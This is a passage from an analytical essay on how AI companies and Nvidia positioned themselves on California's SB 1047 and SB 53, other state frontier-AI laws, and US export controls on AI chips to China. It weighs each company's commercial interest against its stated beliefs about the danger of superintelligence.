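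Motivated reasoning is therefore less likely to explain Amodei's belief in the danger than his belief that a careful company should be among the first to build superintelligence, since somebody will build it anyway. Without that second belief, he would have no reason to run Anthropic. In the January essay he described the temptation as a "trap", because there is so much money in AI that civilization finds it hard to restrain the technology at all. He also wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep the promise, they have less money to gain from fooling themselves, though the other 20% is still a fortune and they would keep control of the company.

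## California's SB 1047 and the transparency laws that followed

A company's position on a bill reveals more than its general statements about superintelligence, because it has to say which duties it would accept. The first big American fight of this kind was over SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024. The California senate passed it 32–1 in May, and the whole legislature approved it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. According to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), the bill would have set a national standard in practice because there was no federal law on the subject. Developers and investors lobbied hard over it, and several put their reasons in writing.

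### What the bill required, and of whom

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that compute, so the bill was aimed at the next generation. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

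Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have described how the company would test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have had to publish it, minus trade secrets. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with little human supervision, if they killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within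 72 hours.

The bill required developers to take reasonable care, a lower standard than guaranteeing that nothing would go wrong. Courts would consider, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparable models. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30% for later violations. If the compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Damages would be extra, and the bill did not cap them.

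The bill also set duties for operators of computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which in 2024 took tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips. At full speed, a cluster that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train one. The operator had to keep these records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. Penalties for operators were small, starting at $50,000.

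Under SB 1047, developers would have paid for the plans, tests and audits, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have paid for the customer checks. Start-ups that trained only cheaper models and companies that only sold chips would have paid nothing. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted the big companies further by requiring cloud operators and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices and banning them from discriminating between customers. This was meant to help start-ups, but the final version dropped it.

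Open-weight developers faced the least predictable burden. The shutdown requirement covered only models under a developer's own control, not copies that other people had downloaded. But developers remained responsible for versions of their models that others fine-tuned, or trained further on new data. Responsibility passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only if they used at least 3×10^25 operations and, in the final text, spent more than $10 million.

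The Assembly committee supported the bill but doubted that an original developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could start to change a model's behavior. Someone could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning that would have made them responsible for it. The later switch to a standard of reasonable care reduced this problem but did not remove it.

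### The opponents' letters

In an August 21 letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said it supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but that the federal government should regulate them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was right, since the letter objects to the safety protocols, for instance, only because state agencies would enforce them.

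A company that wants the same rules at the federal level should support a federal bill that contains them. The frontier-model bill OpenAI said it had endorsed, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which issued non-binding guidance. OpenAI may have thought this was the right first step. But this bill was much lighter than the state bill OpenAI opposed, so its argument about which government should act happened to favor the lighter rules.

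Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with more than $35 billion in committed capital, disclosed that it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, including start-ups and open-source developers. In its letter of August 2, the firm argued that the bill would hurt these companies. It called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because several start-ups it funded had raised more than that to train models. But a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on compute for one model.

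The firm also warned that the bill would soon cover many more models, and said that at least three already exceeded its limit of 3×10^25 operations. But that limit applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The two models that the firm said had clearly passed it, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1, were trained from scratch, so their limit was 10^26. The letter also objected, correctly at the time, that company officers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury and that no cost threshold protected people who fine-tuned models. On August 15 an Assembly committee passed amendments that removed the perjury clause, and the final text included the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

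Meta's objections matched its position as the leading American open-weight developer. In a five-page letter, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of having to meet standards that didn't exist yet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, ThePrint reports. The bill would have covered Google as both a developer and an operator of clusters, giving it more than one reason to object. All of these companies lobbied in Sacramento, and KQED reports that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist there that spring.

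The customer checks also drew opposition from businesses other than the developers. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for a coalition of business groups, warned that customers would leave American cloud companies to avoid the checks. It also compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around the engine. The comparison fits the open-weight problem fairly well, but the bill did not require a guarantee.

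Nvidia seems to have stayed out of the debate over SB 1047. Neither Nvidia nor any chip industry body is among the registered supporters and opponents in the Assembly committee's analysis of June 2024, or in the April list in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The company doesn't seem to have made a public statement on the bill either. Those lists predate the summer's amendments, and a chip maker could also have left the matter to a general trade association, several of which opposed the bill. But silence is roughly what you would expect from a company acting on financial interest, since the bill required nothing of Nvidia. It is harder to explain if Nvidia strongly believed that rules of this kind are harmful, though the company may have had more pressing things to lobby about in 2024.

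### Anthropic, Musk and the employees

Anthropic first responded in July 2024 by offering to support the bill if the legislature amended it. All the changes it wanted would have made the bill less strict. AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation* lists several: no penalties unless a violation led to harm or an imminent risk to the public, no criminal penalties, no new Frontier Model Division to supervise developers, and no customer checks by cloud companies. Dropping the customer checks would have helped Amazon and Google, which had already invested in Anthropic.

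The amendments of August 15 abolished the Frontier Model Division and limited the state's power to act before any harm had happened, but kept the customer checks. Six days later, in a letter signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for. Anthropic said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this, and called the burden on companies like itself feasible. It praised the bill for making companies be honest about their safety plans, since nothing at the time stopped them from making misleading statements. But it worried about vague audit rules, short deadlines for reporting incidents and the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred.

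Anthropic and OpenAI are the most useful pair to compare because both sold access to closed models and already had written safety frameworks of the kind SB 1047 demanded. OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic favored it, even though OpenAI was much larger. If leading companies wanted regulation in order to hold back smaller competitors, OpenAI should have supported the bill and Anthropic should have opposed it.

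Competitive position can still explain part of Anthropic's choice. Anthropic noted in its letter that some companies had adopted no such framework. The bill would have made them write one and let courts compare it with Anthropic's. Anthropic prides itself on its safety work, so it would have expected to do well in that comparison. However, OpenAI and Google could have expected much the same advantage, and they didn't support the bill.

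Belief in the danger doesn't clearly separate the two companies either. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, yet Altman's company opposed the bill. The companies seem to have differed on how soon a law was needed. OpenAI was content to wait for Congress, while Anthropic argued in its letter that dangerous misuse might be possible within one to three years and that Congress would probably not act in time. Even so, Anthropic had first spent weeks trying to make the bill less burdensome for companies like itself, and its letter stopped short of a plain endorsement. Its break with most of its industry and with Google, one of its main investors, has some value as a signal, though supporting the bill in its original form would have been a stronger one.

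Elon Musk's support is harder to explain by self-interest. In a post on August 26, he called the decision "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill (Fortune, 2024). He owned xAI, which trailed OpenAI and was preparing to train models large enough for the bill to cover, and a trailing developer should oppose mandatory testing. He also said he had argued for AI regulation for over 20 years, and in March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

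Musk may have had other reasons to support the bill. He was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, which he had co-founded and was suing, and might have welcomed any law it disliked. He also had a link to the bill's backers. Fortune (2024) had reported in July that xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. But the bill would have bound xAI as tightly as OpenAI, and xAI was less able to spread the cost. Musk's social media post supporting the bill is therefore decent evidence of what he believed, but posting it required little sacrifice, so it is poor evidence of what he would have given up for the bill.

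On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking Newsom to sign, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Employees of these companies usually own shares in them and so share their financial interests, yet some who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. The signatories also had something to gain, since the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers to the state, and they were a small, self-selected share of the workforce. Still, the letter shows that share ownership alone isn't enough to predict which side someone will take.

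### Whether the bill could have raised rivals' costs

Some opponents thought SB 1047 would protect the leading developers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". Salop and Scheffman's theory suggests checking this by comparing what the bill would cost each company relative to its size.

Every figure in this example is an assumption. Suppose that compliance costs every developer the same $5 million a year: $3 million for ten employees at $300,000 each, $1 million for the auditor, and $1 million for lawyers and reporting.

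| Developer | Yearly spending on training (assumed) | Cost as a share, if the rule applied | What SB 1047 would have cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $10 million | 50% | Nothing |
| Newcomer just over the threshold | $100 million | 5% | $5 million |
| Leading developer | $1 billion | 0.5% | $5 million |

Without a threshold, the rule would have been ruinous for the small developer and a negligible expense for the leading one. With the threshold, the small developer pays nothing and gains slightly on the other two. Only the newcomer is at a disadvantage, because it pays ten times as much as the leader in proportion to its spending. If compliance cost $20 million instead of $5 million, the newcomer would pay 20% of its spending and the leader 2%, and a company planning a $105 million training run would have a good reason to cut it to $99 million. So the bill could have raised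 some rivals' costs, but only those of companies about to spend $100 million on compute for a single model. In 2024 these included Meta and xAI, for which $5 million was trivial.

Penalties don't change this much, because they rise with the cost of training, but damages might. A court award of $500 million would hurt a leading developer but put a newcomer out of business, and insurers would presumably charge the newcomer accordingly.

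The bill could more plausibly have hurt start-ups and helped closed developers by making open-weight models scarcer. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the worry that liability would lead companies like Meta to stop releasing them. Many start-ups build on these models because they can't afford to train their own. If Meta and others had stopped releasing them, those start-ups would have had to buy access from a closed developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The bill would then have suppressed a free substitute for the closed developers' product, like the margarine in Stigler's example. This could have hurt even start-ups that never came near the $100 million threshold.

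Meta's and Andreessen Horowitz's opposition fits this account, but OpenAI's doesn't, because OpenAI would have been one of the main beneficiaries. Perhaps OpenAI expected to lose more from its own liability than it would gain from weaker open-weight competition. Anthropic's support is consistent with this account, but also with its stated reason for supporting the bill, and the bill's text doesn't show which mattered more.

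Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. His reason was nearly the opposite of the complaint about entrenchment, because he was objecting to the threshold that kept the bill away from small companies.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) calls the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plans, whistleblower protections and incident reports, though the reports are now due within 15 days instead of 72 hours. It left out the shutdown capability, the yearly audit, the customer checks and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

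New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. If complying cost the assumed $5 million, the smallest company covered would spend 1% of its revenue, and companies below the threshold would spend nothing. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

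Companies were friendlier to these laws than they had been to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, without the qualifiers "likely" and "not certain" that it had used about SB 1047. OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53, but it asked Newsom to count developers as compliant if they already met federal or European safety commitments, and it welcomed the law after he signed it. Both companies expressed support for the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it in December 2025, but they continued to ask for a federal law.

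The lighter rules are enough to explain Anthropic's change of position. SB 53 dropped or softened most of what Anthropic had objected to in its 2024 letter, including the audits, the customer checks and the short reporting deadline. It also dropped things that Anthropic had said were needed. In the letter, Anthropic listed transparency as one of three essentials and warned that on its own it would leave companies facing only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval" if their safety plans were weak. A company whose fears had grown since 2024 would have had reason to find SB 53 inadequate. Anthropic may have endorsed it as the best law available, but SB 53 burdens the company less than SB 1047 would have, so endorsing it is weaker evidence of the company's beliefs than endorsing SB 1047 would have been.

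OpenAI's case is different because its main objection in 2024 was to states regulating frontier models at all. That objection applied equally to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so if it had been decisive, OpenAI should have fought them too. Either OpenAI had always cared more about how heavy the rules were than about which government wrote them, or it had concluded that some state law was coming and that it might as well help shape it. Its request about federal and European commitments suggests the second explanation, since a company asks for its existing commitments to count when it expects to face new requirements. Supporting the RAISE Act was even easier after SB 53 passed, because the companies already had to publish safety plans for California and preparing nearly the same plans for a second state added little work.

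There is less evidence that views of the danger itself had changed, at least by the end of 2025. A law that costs companies more than SB 53 would be a better test. SB 315 could be one, because it brings back the yearly audit, one of the provisions that made Anthropic uneasy in 2024. The companies' positions on SB 315 before it passed are less clear.

Anthropic wrote in its 2024 letter that detailed safety rules could make more sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew which practices worked. By June 2026, a little under two years later, the company was asking for binding rules that included mandatory testing. Its value had risen enormously by then, but it made the forecast before most of that rise, so it can reasonably say that it didn't invent the position for its investors.

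Huang moved the other way. In December 2025 he was in Washington to argue against limits on chip exports, and he warned that state AI laws would harm American innovation and national security, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. In 2024 Nvidia had apparently said nothing about SB 1047, a bill with audits, liability and checks on its biggest customers. A year later Huang was attacking state laws in general, although SB 53, the main one on frontier models, required much less of those customers and nothing of Nvidia. The direct cost of the rules can't explain his opposition. He may have feared that many more states would follow California, or come to think that all such laws are a mistake. By then he was also spending much more time with politicians.

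## The dispute over selling AI chips to China

Of the disputed rules, export controls most directly cost chip makers money. SB 1047 imposed no requirements on Nvidia, but since 2022 the US government has decided which of Nvidia's data-center chips Chinese customers may buy, and it has changed those rules several times. Nvidia's filings show how each change affected its sales, so we can compare what the company said with what it had at stake financially.

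### Designing chips to fit the limits

The US government published its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It cited military reasons, not superintelligence. Companies needed a license to sell a chip to China if it reached both of two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a similarly slowed version of the newer H100.

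Slower links are a handicap because developers train a model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share results. But good engineers can partly work around this handicap. The H800 also did most of the calculations used in AI as fast as the H100. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The government rewrote the limits in October 2023. It stopped considering the links between chips and instead scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a license, and one that scored 2,400 or more needed a government review if its performance was high enough for its area. The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China,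 the H20, did 148 trillion and scored 2,368.

The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's computing power, which made it poor for training models. But it moved data in and out of memory faster, which made it good for serving users, because memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The H20 sold well, and Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong doubled to $25 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its *Segment Information* (2026).

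### Licenses, a revenue share and the H200

On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China too. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, since few customers elsewhere wanted a deliberately weakened chip.

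The government relented in July. In August, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law bars the government from charging for export licenses. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licenses but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them.

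By then the Chinese government was the bigger obstacle. Its regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had not helped by saying on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Kress reported on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that H20 sales were about $50 million, out of $57 billion in total revenue for the quarter.

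In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's computing power and more memory. By the government's scoring, it is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the change followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. In January 2026 the government began to review applications individually, and a 25% tariff replaced the 15% share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the license requires an inspection in the United States before the chip goes to China. The chip is therefore subject to an American import tariff, which avoids the problem with export taxes. Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

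The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But the Chinese government held back approval for large imports, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its licensed sales over the two quarters to October were less than $3.3 billion, or about $5,500 for each chip in Hong Kong, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of those chips as sales, or many may have arrived by another route.

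On November 17, 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips to China. She didn't say why or for how long.

The table gives Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. The quarterly and half-year figures come partly from subtracting one filing's totals from another's.

| Period | Rules at the time | China revenue | Share of total |
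|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | 2022 controls, tightened in October 2023 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | H20 sold without a license | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | H20 license required from April 9 | $9.7 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | H20 blocked for nearly all of the quarter | $4.0 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to January 2026 | H20 licensed, Beijing discouraging purchases | $6.0 billion | 5% |
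| Quarter to April 2026 | H200 licensed, none shipped | $4.6 billion | 6% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | First H200 shipments | $7.9 billion | 8% |

(Nvidia used to count by billing address, which gives lower figures for some years. On that measure China was 26% of revenue in the year to January 2022, before the controls, and 13% in the year to January 2025.)

Nvidia put its licensed chip sales to China at $2.4 billion, or 2% of revenue, for the quarter to October 2026. That figure excludes its other sales to Chinese companies. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia shipped no H20s or H200s to China but earned $4.6 billion from customers headquartered there. Some of that must have come from gaming cards and other products outside the controls. Nvidia also cautions that its chips may end up outside the country where the customer is headquartered. For example, a Chinese manufacturer may build servers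 for an American buyer, or a Chinese internet company may equip a data center in Malaysia.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, covers some of this offshore business. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop companies from getting around the controls by using American chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever the data center is. They also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to a company based in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia with little more than a reporting duty, while a Malaysian competitor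 has to wait for a license. This part of the rule could cost Nvidia more than losing the H200 trade, and it helps some of Nvidia's largest customers.

### Nvidia's argument

In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. By October he put it at zero. He valued the market at $50 billion a year and argued that its profits would fund American research if Nvidia was allowed to earn them, and Chinese research otherwise. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

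He also argues that the controls create the competitors they are supposed to hold back. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to use Huawei's, which are slower and have worse software. If they can't buy Nvidia's, Huawei gains customers, money and many engineers who report its bugs.

The third part of the argument is about software. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips using CUDA, a set of tools the company has been building for nearly twenty years. Moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code, which keeps customers loyal. But the difficulty of switching could work against Nvidia if Chinese developers, who release many of the most popular open-weight models, began to tune them for Huawei chips first. A company in Brazil or Indonesia that wanted to run those models might then buy Huawei hardware. Huang treats this as a contest over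 whose standard the world adopts, like the one over mobile networks, in which Huawei sold its equipment to much of the world.

Nvidia tells investors much the same. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, it warns that demand for its products could fall if open-source models run mainly on competitors' platforms. A warning to investors is decent evidence that the company believes this could happen. However, the risk in the filing is to Nvidia, while Huang describes a loss to the United States. Nvidia's loss would also be America's only if the country's position in AI depends more on who sells the chips than on who has them.

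Huang said in July 2025 that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. That may be true of a weapon that needs chips for decades, but the argument is less convincing for an AI model that a Chinese company can train once and keep using after a cutoff.

### Anthropic's argument and the exchange of May 2025

Amodei thinks that who has the chips matters most. In January 2025, his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that more efficient training makes chips, and controls on them, more important. It appeared days after DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model had cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day and led many people to conclude that clever engineering had made both less important. Amodei reasoned that smarter models are so valuable that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend as much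 as before, or more, to get a better model. A country with ten times the chips would therefore benefit ten times as much from each new technique.

He said DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months old, and that its lower cost was about what the existing trend predicted. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such AI. If it couldn't, perhaps only the United States and its allies would, and they might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI. He did not want China's government to have that lead because he expected the government to use it for military dominance.

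His January 2026 essay compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He was mocking the idea that America wins whenever the world uses its products. That idea holds for telephone networks, where each sale adds to the seller's influence, but not for warheads, because the danger is that the buyer has them.

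Whether chips are more like telephone networks or warheads depends largely on how powerful AI will become. If AI becomes an important but ordinary technology, Huang's comparison is reasonable and the lost sales are a real loss. If superintelligence is a few years off and will decide who dominates militarily, $50 billion a year is a trivial price for keeping it from a rival. The two men's different beliefs therefore lead to different policies here. But the nuclear comparison is exaggerated even on Amodei's assumptions, because warheads have no civilian use, while most of the AI chips in China do civilian work. The 2022 controls were based on a middle position, that chips help a rival's military enough to justify restricting them whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

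The companies argued about this in public in the spring of 2025. In January, the Biden administration had issued a "diffusion rule" that divided the world into three tiers and capped chip exports to the middle one, which included countries such as India and Switzerland. On April 30, two weeks before the rule was due to take effect, Anthropic published a defense of it. Anthropic suggested letting middle-tier countries with secure data centers buy more chips, but it also wanted to lower the number that buyers there could get without a license, because smugglers could split their orders to stay below the limit. It said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters.

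Nvidia replied the next day that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics. It added that China had half the world's AI researchers, and that America could not "manipulate regulators" to win. The smuggling stories were partly true. Customs officers in southern China had found computer processors under a woman's false belly, and officers in Hong Kong had found graphics cards in a shipment of lobsters. Neither haul contained data-center chips, so Anthropic had chosen colorful examples over relevant ones. Nvidia's reply was worse, because the company used the silliness of the examples to dismiss a real problem. The Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule two weeks later.

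### Smuggling and Chinese chip output

That same month Huang said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips, and pointed out that some of Nvidia's systems weigh nearly two tons. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because smugglers keep their sales secret. If the median is right and the chips were all H100s, they had about as much computing power as 935,000 H20s, so smuggling may have added nearly as much to China's training capacity as a large part of the legal trade did.

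Court cases have since proved that chips are being smuggled. On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A larger investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want to know whether officials mishandled that investigation.

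Both sides can use smuggling as evidence. Chinese buyers want the chips badly enough to pay extra and break the law, which would be odd if Huawei's were nearly as good. Smuggling also shows that some chips get through despite the controls. Anthropic concludes that the government should enforce the controls better, while someone on Nvidia's side could conclude that they create resentment toward America without achieving their purpose.

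Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would have equaled three years of production at that rate. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output that year had about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's. He expected that percentage to fall because Nvidia was growing faster.

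These estimates weaken Huang's claim that controls speed up Chinese rivals. Huawei had enough customers in 2025, but it was short of factories that could make advanced chips and of the fast memory those chips use, partly because other export controls keep the best manufacturing equipment out of China. Extra customers don't help Huawei much if it can't fill the orders it has. Over ten years, though, a guaranteed home market would attract investment in those factories, so Huang could be right about the 2030s even if he is wrong about the near future. China's drive to make its own chips also began well before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first large AI chip in 2019.

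Both sides can cite Beijing's behavior since the summer of 2025 as evidence. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, China's government restricted imports even though its own companies wanted more compute. Huang can argue that Beijing learned from the controls not to depend on American chips, and that the controls therefore lost the market. His critics can reply that if Beijing will turn down the H200, a chip six times better than the H20, to protect Huawei, then selling chips was never going to keep China dependent. The critics' argument seems stronger as a guide to what to do now, but it doesn't show that Huang's explanation of how this happened is wrong.

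The strongest testimony for Anthropic's side came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His account is more credible because a Chinese developer had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

### What Anthropic gains from the controls

Whatever it believes about superintelligence, Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the controls, because Chinese developers compete with it and give away the weights of models that cost a fraction as much to use. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, which gives it another reason to want them to have fewer chips.

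The controls might also leave more chips for Anthropic, but so far this benefit has been tiny. If every chip in Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China had gone to other buyers, they would have received about 2% more. If those sales had reached Huang's figure of $50 billion a year, the increase would be closer to 12%, a useful gain when chips are scarce. Anthropic also runs much of its work on Google's and Amazon's chips, though Nvidia competes with both companies for the same factories and memory.

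Some of the record is harder to explain by interest. Amodei told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that the country should secure its AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models themselves, at a time when Chinese models posed little commercial threat to Anthropic. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, including their foreign subsidiaries. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic bore that loss alone, while its competitors were free to pick up the customers, so it is a costly signal in Spence's sense. (It probably also earned the company some goodwill in Washington, and it kept Claude away from companies that might copy it.)

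Nvidia's investment in Anthropic did not stop Amodei from criticizing Nvidia's main political goal. Two months after agreeing to take the money, he called the H200 decision crazy at Davos and made his comparison with North Korea.

OpenAI had much the same interest as Anthropic in having weaker Chinese competitors, and was also desperate for compute. But Altman said in August 2025 that his instinct was that export controls don't work, since China could build its own factories or find other ways around them. Because the two companies had similar interests, something else must explain Anthropic's enthusiasm for the controls, most likely Amodei's belief that the next few years will decide who leads.

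### The GAIN AI Act

Self-interest is easier to see in the case of the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also backed it. The bill would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or other countries of concern. A company applying for an export license would have had to certify, among other things, that it had no backlog of American orders and wasn't giving the foreign buyer a better price. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill, which it passed 77–20 in October 2025.

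Companies have commercial reasons to take a side on this bill, whatever they believe about superintelligence. It would move customers like Amazon and Microsoft up the queue for chips and take away some of Nvidia's freedom to choose its buyers, and the companies took sides accordingly. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that Microsoft publicly supported the bill, that officials at Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that they did too, and that Anthropic was in favor. Google and Meta had taken no position. Nvidia strongly opposed the bill, saying that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill would fix a problem that didn't exist.

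Microsoft's record makes its motives fairly plain. In February 2025 it attacked the diffusion rule, an export control that would have limited the data centers it could build abroad. It later supported the GAIN AI Act, an export control that would get it more chips. Because the act served its business, Microsoft's support is weak evidence that it fears China or superintelligence. The same is true of Anthropic's support. Amazon had another motive, since its own chips compete with Nvidia's.

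Nvidia's opposition to the bill is puzzling because the company would not lose much revenue in the quarter whether chips were plentiful or scarce. If chips are plentiful, American buyers already have all they want and decline the offer, so Nvidia faces only some paperwork and delay. If chips are scarce, an American buyer takes the chip that a Chinese one would have bought, and Nvidia still makes a sale. Nvidia must therefore have been worried about something other than that quarter's revenue.

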